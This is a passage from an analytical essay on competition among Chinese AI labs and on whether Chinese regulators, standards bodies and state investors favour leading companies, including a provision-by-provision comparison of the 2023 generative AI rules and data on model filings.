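Lin and Wang agree that competition among Chinese labs is fierce. Lin argues that market forces drive it at least as much as policy does. Wang gives more weight to industrial policy, saying that state money helped create more companies than the market could support and that private investors followed official signals.

The timing suggests that AI subsidies did not start the rivalry among Chinese labs. China already had 130 models by mid-2023. Most compute vouchers and the national AI fund came later, so they can't have caused the first rush, though older local funds were already investing in AI companies. The release of ChatGPT explains much better why so many companies entered within a few months. Subsidies may have done more to keep labs going afterwards.

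DeepSeek also fits the subsidy argument poorly, because it was still running on its founder's own wealth (Dina 2026, *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*) when it started the price war. Lin wrote in June 2026 that the national AI fund would lead DeepSeek's first funding round, and took this as a sign that the state was drawing the lab closer, but the fund ended up with only a tiny stake.

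The 2020–22 enforcement campaign against the platforms may have made room for the labs, and Jernite and colleagues partly credit it for China's less concentrated technology sector. But the platforms were taking customers from each other well before the campaign, as Alibaba's falling share of online retail shows. When language models arrived, each platform had a strong reason to build its own rather than depend on a competitor, whatever the regulators did. ByteDance's 1 percent price for Doubao looks like the same behaviour as the platforms' discounts on shopping and food.

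Movement of researchers between labs probably helped competition. Lin points out that China's leading AI companies are all within a two-hour flight of each other and constantly hire one another's researchers. This spreads methods quickly and makes it hard for a lab to keep a lead. But the richest companies can offer researchers the most, so a small lab can lose all its researchers to them.

Open-weight release has a more direct effect on prices. Suppose a lab publishes a model that costs 2 yuan per million tokens to run, and the lab charges 6 yuan for access. Another company can download the model and offer it for 3. The lab then has to lower its price or lose customers, even though nobody has matched its research. Some companies in China make a business of this. PPIO, a cloud company that hosts models, came sixth in IDC's ranking of language-model revenue, according to JRJ's brief.

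Lin attributes the many open releases to competition at home and the shortage of chips, since a lab with few machines can spread its model by letting others run it on theirs. If Lin is right, open release is partly a result of the rivalry as well as a cause of it. Open release can also harm competition, because once anyone can run a model, the advantage goes to whoever has the cheapest machines. Jernite and colleagues cite researchers who argue that open resources mostly benefit the companies best able to use them at scale. Cheap open models could therefore weaken the leading labs and strengthen Alibaba's cloud.

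American export controls have also had opposing effects on concentration. They made chips scarce, which favours companies that already have them. But they also limited how far the platforms could outspend everyone else, since even Tencent couldn't get all the chips it wanted. With unlimited access to Nvidia's best products, the platforms might have built a lead that no independent lab could match.

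Competition between the platforms and the release of open weights seem to explain the price cuts best, while public money probably has more to do with how many smaller companies are still in business. This judgement is based on timing and a few prominent cases, and it could be tested better.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Cities introduced compute vouchers at different times, but export controls, ChatGPT, DeepSeek's open models and the platforms' price war each reached every city at the same time. A researcher could therefore compare the number of companies developing models in cities that adopted vouchers early with the number in cities that adopted them late. The CAC's public lists of registered AI services include each service's location.

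With invented numbers, suppose the early cities went from 20 developers to 50 over two years, while the late cities, still without vouchers, went from 20 to 40. The estimated effect of the vouchers is

(50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 developers

The other 20 new developers in the early cities would probably have appeared anyway. The researcher would have to check that both groups of cities were growing at the same rate before any vouchers were introduced, because cities with a booming AI industry may adopt them first. Companies that moved only to collect the subsidy should count in the city they came from. The same design could test whether vouchers help companies survive.

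This comparison can't measure the effects of nationwide causes. Comparing text and video models is useful for those because both face the same regulators and chip controls, many of the same companies sell both, and cities' model vouchers can often pay for either. But video models have had fewer close substitutes than text models, which have many. TMTPost cites press reports that ByteDance's model services had a gross margin above 55 percent in the first half of 2026. After Lunar New Year, some paying users of the company's video app waited more than three hours for a clip.

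Prices per token are a poor way to compare video and text services because a video token takes a different amount of computing from a text token. A researcher would instead need to track each service's margin over time. Kuaishou's Kling video model earned more than 850 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier, and is competing for film and advertising customers. If ByteDance's margin on video falls as Kling improves, while subsidies and enforcement stay the same, competition is the likely cause.

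## Who shapes the rules: testing for regulatory capture

Chinese AI companies have helped shape the rules they work under. In the best-documented case, the CAC softened its 2023 rules on generative AI after companies and scholars objected to a draft. Most of the changes helped nearly every developer, which suggests that the government was trying to speed up growth rather than serve a few favoured firms. But the evidence is thin, because companies in China do most of their lobbying in private.

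### What capture would look like

Outsiders can't see why an official made a decision, but they can check four things:

| What to check | What would suggest capture | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules | Leading companies draft them and newcomers have no part | Leading companies have the expertise |
| Who gains when a rule changes | Costs fall for leading companies but not for their rivals | Officials wanted the industry to grow |
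| Whom the regulator punishes | Small firms, for things that large ones also do | Large firms comply better |
| Whether the regulator owns shares in firms it oversees | It goes easier on those firms | It uses the shares to control them |

SAMR's fines against the large platforms are evidence against capture of the competition regulator. They are only weak evidence about the CAC, which writes many of the rules for AI.

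China has no public register comparable to the one in the United States, where companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying Congress. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, by the legal researchers Sun and Zeng, uses public statements by companies and lawyers to infer what they probably told the CAC about its 2023 draft.

Finding no sign of lobbying is therefore weak evidence that none took place. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that there is a 50 percent chance that companies have captured an agency. If capture leaves public traces with probability d, and an honest agency never leaves any, then after a search that finds nothing

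Chance of capture = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

Where disclosure is good and d is 0.8, the chance falls from 50 to 17 percent. Where lobbying is hidden and d is 0.2, it falls only to 44 percent. (These values are invented.)

### The 2023 rules, provision by provision

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and approved a final version internally on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) reports that the CAC and six other agencies issued the rules on 10 July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls this three-month turnaround unusually quick.

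The table compares the draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), with the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from AGORA (2023), an archive of AI laws. The last column is a judgement about who benefits.

| Subject | April draft | July rules | Who gained most |
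|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use and research | Unclear | Exempt if the public can't use the service | Research labs and business customers |
| Training data | Developers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | They must take effective measures to improve it | All developers |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take steps to make it more accurate | All developers |
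| Illegal content | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities | All developers, though the duty to report is new |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Makers of specialised tools |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban dropped | Companies with many users |
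| Fines where other laws set none | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though officials can suspend a service | All developers |
| Use of data, algorithms or platforms against rivals | No unfair competition | No unfair competition or monopolies | Smaller rivals |

The most important change was probably dropping the requirement that companies guarantee their training data was true. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and none could guarantee that all of it was true. If every company is breaking a rule, officials can choose whom to punish, and a company with good connections has less to fear. Dropping the requirement therefore helped unconnected newcomers at least as much as it helped Baidu or Alibaba.

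Two of the changes had a clearer effect on competition. Ending the profiling ban most helps platforms with hundreds of millions of users, although China's personal-information law still applies. The new wording on monopolies works against the same platforms, at least on paper. The final rules also provide for public training-data platforms and more sharing of computing resources, which a company without its own data needs more than Tencent does.

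### Who asked for the changes

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment report that Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific suggestions, while Baidu and other big technology companies lobbied quietly for similar changes. Baidu had an obvious reason to lobby, because it had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft came out and couldn't have guaranteed that every answer was true.

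Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi and four companies known for facial recognition (SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk), along with research institutes connected to the MIIT. They write only that several changes "appear attributable" to this feedback. The CAC approved the final version 13 days after the comment period closed, so it may have decided on some of the changes before reading all the comments.

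Baidu got much of what it wanted, but so did its competitors. By 4 September, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer their services to the public. A regulator captured by Baidu would have had little reason to approve ten others so quickly.

The government also had its own reasons to relax the draft, since the economy was weak and Chinese models were behind American ones. The NDRC, whose main concern is growth, signed the final rules second, after the CAC. The Carnegie researchers suggest another reason, which may have become clearer later. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a politically unacceptable answer is less dangerous to the Communist Party than a post that millions share.

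Officials made few political concessions. Services still had to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the final rules extended that duty to users. The companies seem to have succeeded where their interests matched the government's. Better evidence of capture would be a change that helped leading companies and that the government would otherwise have opposed. It is hard to find such a change in these rules.

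### The delayed AI law

China was considering a comprehensive AI law when ChatGPT appeared, but put it off and adjusted its existing rules. It still had no such law in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026).

Other rules have filled part of the gap. The national legislature added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, and these took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. Separate rules for AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft regulations that month to promote their AI industries. On 31 July the NDRC promised to speed up work on the general law, according to a bulletin from a Chinese industrial-security research centre.

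The delay could help leading labs by sparing them new duties. But a collection of separate rules can also be harder for a small company to follow, since it may need a lawyer to work out which ones apply.

Scholars have also drafted AI laws. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, drafted by a group of academics led by Zhang and Yang, would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. That would benefit AI companies at the expense of writers and publishers, and it would also help small labs, which are less able than platforms to afford licences. Zhang Linghan had earlier argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security, so the draft may reflect her own views rather than those of any company.

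If the government publishes a draft of its own law, researchers could test for capture by repeating the 2023 comparison, looking especially for duties that depend on a company's size. A rule that applied only to the largest models would put the burden on leading labs, while requiring every developer to keep a large compliance team would weigh more heavily on smaller ones.

### How standards become costs

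Technical standards turn a vague duty into something a company can test. TC260, a national information-security standards committee associated with the CAC, does much of this work for generative AI. While the CAC was finishing the 2023 rules, TC260 listed 48 standards it planned to produce, including three on generative AI.

Its most important document on the subject, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, describes how developers should check their data and their models' answers. The version issued in February 2024 specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90 percent. The Carnegie researchers call the requirements highly burdensome, but say they made it clearer how to comply. This clarity greatly helps newcomers without connections in the CAC.

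Large platforms can pass these tests more cheaply because they already employ people to review posts and videos. Developers with small budgets find it hardest to afford the preparation, as they do with adapting software to Chinese chips. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* warns that national standards may leave smaller developers with months of paperwork.

Companies also help to write standards. The 2023 drafting group for language models left out the four leading independent labs, and its members could favour tests that suit their own products. This is one of the better reasons to suspect capture. But the members also had engineers who understood the technology, and membership alone doesn't show that they used their position against rivals.

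The next standards could matter more. In July 2026 China's standards authority approved work on a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Companies can often ignore a voluntary standard if they can show that they are safe in some other way, but they will have to follow a compulsory one, so it will matter a great deal which companies help to draft it.

### Filing as a barrier to entry

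Companies usually have to file the models they offer to the public, and the Carnegie researchers report that CAC teams closely check how these models answer politically sensitive questions. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local branch of the CAC.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026). The yearly figures below combine this total with counts from the Carnegie Endowment and China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*.

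| Period | New filings | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | About 400 | Over 700 |
| January to October 2026 | About 500 | 1,245 |

Filings have continued to speed up. Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026) reports a total of 988 at the end of June, 257 more than four months earlier. That is about 64 a month, as many as in the whole of 2023. A system designed to protect a few companies would not normally approve so many others.

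These totals count services, and one company can file several. They also leave out companies that failed or gave up. To measure the barrier properly, a researcher would need the number of applications and how long each one took.

Beijing's city government says it guides each applicant individually and has cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). A start-up that spends 5 million yuan a month would spend 10 million yuan during that wait before it could earn anything from the public, while a platform could keep selling its older models.

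The quality of local help may affect where companies start. In January 2026 Beijing had about 30 percent of all filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Many leading labs are based there anyway, so the figure doesn't prove that Beijing's officials are easier to deal with.

Foreign brands can also complete the process. In November 2026, Yicai reported a filing that extended Apple's AI service to tablets and laptops.

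The easier route for apps lets small companies enter quickly, but it also makes them depend on models that have already passed. A new lab that hasn't filed can't supply them, however good its model is. Some cities add to the advantage of filed models by offering vouchers that can be spent only on them.

### The five companies in the CAC's July notice

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, including companies' failure to file their services. In July it announced that it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and had removed over 6 million pieces of illegal or harmful content and nine open-source datasets.

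The notice named Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax (under its Chinese name, Xiyu) and DeepSeek. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology policy, describes the results as those of an investigation "involving" the five companies, which makes them sound like suspects. But the CAC's original text, carried by Xinhua, presents them as good examples:

- Huawei had added checks for filings and AI labels to its app store.
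- Alibaba had improved its tools for spotting illegal content.
- Zhipu had built a model to review long conversations in which a user's intention changes.
- MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software.
- DeepSeek was screening its training data for signs of tampering.

The notice doesn't report a penalty against any of the five. It also doesn't identify the owners of the 14,000 products, so we can't tell whether small developers bore most of the punishment. The CAC fined Didi, a powerful company, 8 billion yuan in 2022, but it has yet to penalize a leading AI lab as severely.

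Huawei's role is the most relevant to competition because the company develops its own AI models and now checks the paperwork of other companies' apps before people can download them. An app store owner in that position could delay a competitor's app and blame the rules. The CAC doesn't mention any such case, but an independent appeals process would make abuse less likely.

The CAC may also have a conflict of interest. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the law professors Cheng and Lim (2025), reports that an investment fund controlled by the CAC has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. The fund therefore owns part of a subsidiary of a company that the CAC praised. The money at stake is probably too small to influence the CAC's decisions, and the shares may be more useful for controlling Alibaba.

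### Local favourites

A city that owns part of an AI company has a reason to favour it. Suppose a city paid 300 million yuan for a stake in a lab that needs one more big customer before it can list on a stock market. A rival offers to do the city's work for 2 million yuan less. Choosing its own lab costs the city an extra 2 million yuan but may save its 300 million yuan investment.

National funding can strengthen this incentive. American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get capital from the national AI fund. Their officials then need the investments to look successful.

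The clearest example of local protection is DeepSeek, which was still privately funded in 2025. That year, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the authorities in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. The instruction to headhunters protected DeepSeek from rivals that wanted its researchers.

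The province also restricted DeepSeek and its employees, some of whom reportedly had to hand in their passports. It seems to have been guarding sensitive technology, and the company may not have asked for the restrictions. But the policy can weaken competition whatever its purpose, because it slows the movement of researchers between labs.

### Corruption in the chip fund

In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency said it was investigating Ding Wenwu, president of the Big Fund, which invests in chips. In The Wire China, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang notes that American critics of state investment point to widespread corruption and waste in China's semiconductor funds. DiPippo and colleagues find that corruption has also exposed serious weaknesses in local guidance funds.

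A dishonest official can easily hide a favour in an investment fund's deals. Nobody knows exactly what a young company is worth, so overpaying for its shares would look like an optimistic investment. If a fund pays 100 million yuan for shares worth 60 million, the owner could pass 10 million of the excess to the official and keep the other 30 million.

Corruption differs from regulatory capture because a company can buy a single decision without changing any rule. But it can damage competition in the same way, by giving the company money that better rivals don't get. The risk is greatest in chipmaking, where single investments are huge and few companies qualify for them. The risk also matters for AI labs, because the Big Fund supplied nearly all the money for the national AI fund.

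### How the state influences companies

The state has several ways to influence a company without owning much of it. One is a special management share, often called a golden share. The Communist Party first proposed these in 2013 for state media companies that were being restructured, and has since extended them to private technology companies. Cheng and Lim explain that the stake is often just 1 percent but can come with a board seat and a veto over investments or senior appointments.

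An ordinary shareholder with 1 percent of the votes can almost never block anything, so these special rights are worth far more to the state than the shares themselves.

Political posts are another channel of influence. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies that found only five whose founder or controller had no formal ties to the party-state. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held seats in the national legislature or its advisory body. Cheng and Lim see these posts as a way for the state to influence companies. The posts could also help companies influence the state, because a founder with a seat can meet the people who write the laws.

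A state investor can also be a customer. A subsidiary of China Mobile bought a stake in iFlytek and signed an agreement to work with it on voice technology. iFlytek then set up a strategy committee with at least one director chosen by China Mobile. That director might push iFlytek to follow state policy, but might just as well persuade China Mobile to keep buying from iFlytek.

DiPippo and colleagues warn that this control, by bringing politics into investment and corporate governance, may lead to worse economic decisions, even as companies follow state priorities more closely.

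### Police contracts and facial recognition

Government contracts can give a company both money and data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja and two co-authors studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that sold software to the police. They compared contracts in places with many police surveillance cameras, which supply more data, with contracts in places with few. Companies whose contracts gave them more data went on to develop considerably more software for commercial customers.

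In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won contracts then produced more software for government and commercial customers and were more likely to export. The researchers detected no harm to companies without contracts, which is evidence against the idea that the winners squeezed them out.

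Cheng and Lim doubt that government data gives companies such an advantage. They point out that contracts and regulations tightly limit how companies can use it, and that companies often prefer public, synthetic or their own data. Both findings could be right, since a company might have to give up the police videos but still benefit from what its engineers learned by working with them.

The results probably apply less to language models, because police videos are very useful for recognising faces but not for writing or programming. A lab could still gain from a large government contract, mainly through income and reputation.

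### The state as a platform company

Angela Huyue Zhang and S. Alex Yang, a professor at London Business School, offer the most favourable interpretation of this system. In *China scaling AI like platform company* (2026), they argue that the Chinese government acts more like a platform company than a central planner, designing markets in which companies have to compete hard. Zhang calls this "platform state capitalism".

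Apple, for example, doesn't write most of the apps in its store. It attracts developers, sets the rules and makes it hard to leave. On Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, Zhang and Yang describe three similar steps for the Chinese state:

1. **Grow.** The government brings companies and customers into a new market with subsidies and other incentives, such as special licence plates for electric cars.
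2. **Govern.** It sets standards and moderates competition, for instance by making large companies pay their suppliers within 60 days.
3. **Guard.** It keeps valuable technology and companies in the country, as it did when it made Meta give up Manus.

The theory explains why China can dominate an industry in which most companies earn very little. The benefits are cheap products and reliable suppliers, and the state doesn't need any one company to be highly profitable. The theory also fits the rush of companies into electric vehicles and humanoid robots, and the later failure of many electric-vehicle makers.

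Zhang applies the same reasoning to the national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek. On her account, the fund wants DeepSeek's models to run well on Chinese chips so that developers around the world have a reason to use those chips. She therefore rejects the view that the state is simply backing a national champion.

Platform companies often favour their own products. SAMR fined Alibaba for abusing its control of a marketplace, and the state could similarly favour its own companies when it sets the rules and owns some of the competitors. Zhang herself warns that an American government with shares in an AI lab might hesitate to act against it. The same conflict of interest exists in China, especially where the CAC's fund owns shares in companies that the CAC regulates.

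DeepSeek is also weaker evidence than it seems. It had already worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models before the national AI fund invested, so the investment can't have caused that work. If the policy succeeds, it may also strengthen Huawei. Huawei already leads the most protected part of the industry, so the state could help one chipmaker dominate even while encouraging competition between AI labs.

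The theory is also hard to disprove because it can explain both the entry of many companies (the state is growing the market) and the failure of most of them (the state is letting competition work). Zhang and Yang could make it easier to test by predicting which industries will consolidate and when. They would also need to explain how to tell a deliberate surplus of companies from the waste that happens when every province copies the same plan.

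### Cheng and Lim on mutual dependence

Cheng and Lim argue, more cautiously, that the Chinese state and private AI companies depend on each other in three ways. As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake and leaves daily business to the founders. As a regulator, it relies heavily on local subsidies to persuade companies to follow national goals, and companies help shape the rules. As a customer, it buys AI products but limits access to its data.

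Their best evidence is a table of the 15 companies that the science ministry named as "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. State investors owned an average of 6.17 percent of these companies in December 2024. Ten had no state shareholders. State investors owned 41.6 percent of the surveillance company Hikvision, and without it the average falls to 3.6 percent.

These figures probably understate the state's presence, because they cover the parent company wherever it is listed. The table shows zero for Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, although the CAC's fund has stakes in Alibaba and Tencent subsidiaries. Counting golden shares would hardly change the average, because their power comes from special rights rather than size.

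The list is also old. It includes several facial-recognition companies but not DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax, so it is a poor guide to who now influences the rules for language models.

Cheng and Lim show convincingly that private companies do more than carry out orders. But a regulator that negotiates with companies could be learning from them or serving them, and "collaborative" could describe either. Cheng and Lim say they don't try to measure outcomes. To tell partnership from capture, someone would have to find out which companies asked for each rule change, and whether their smaller rivals were better or worse off afterwards.
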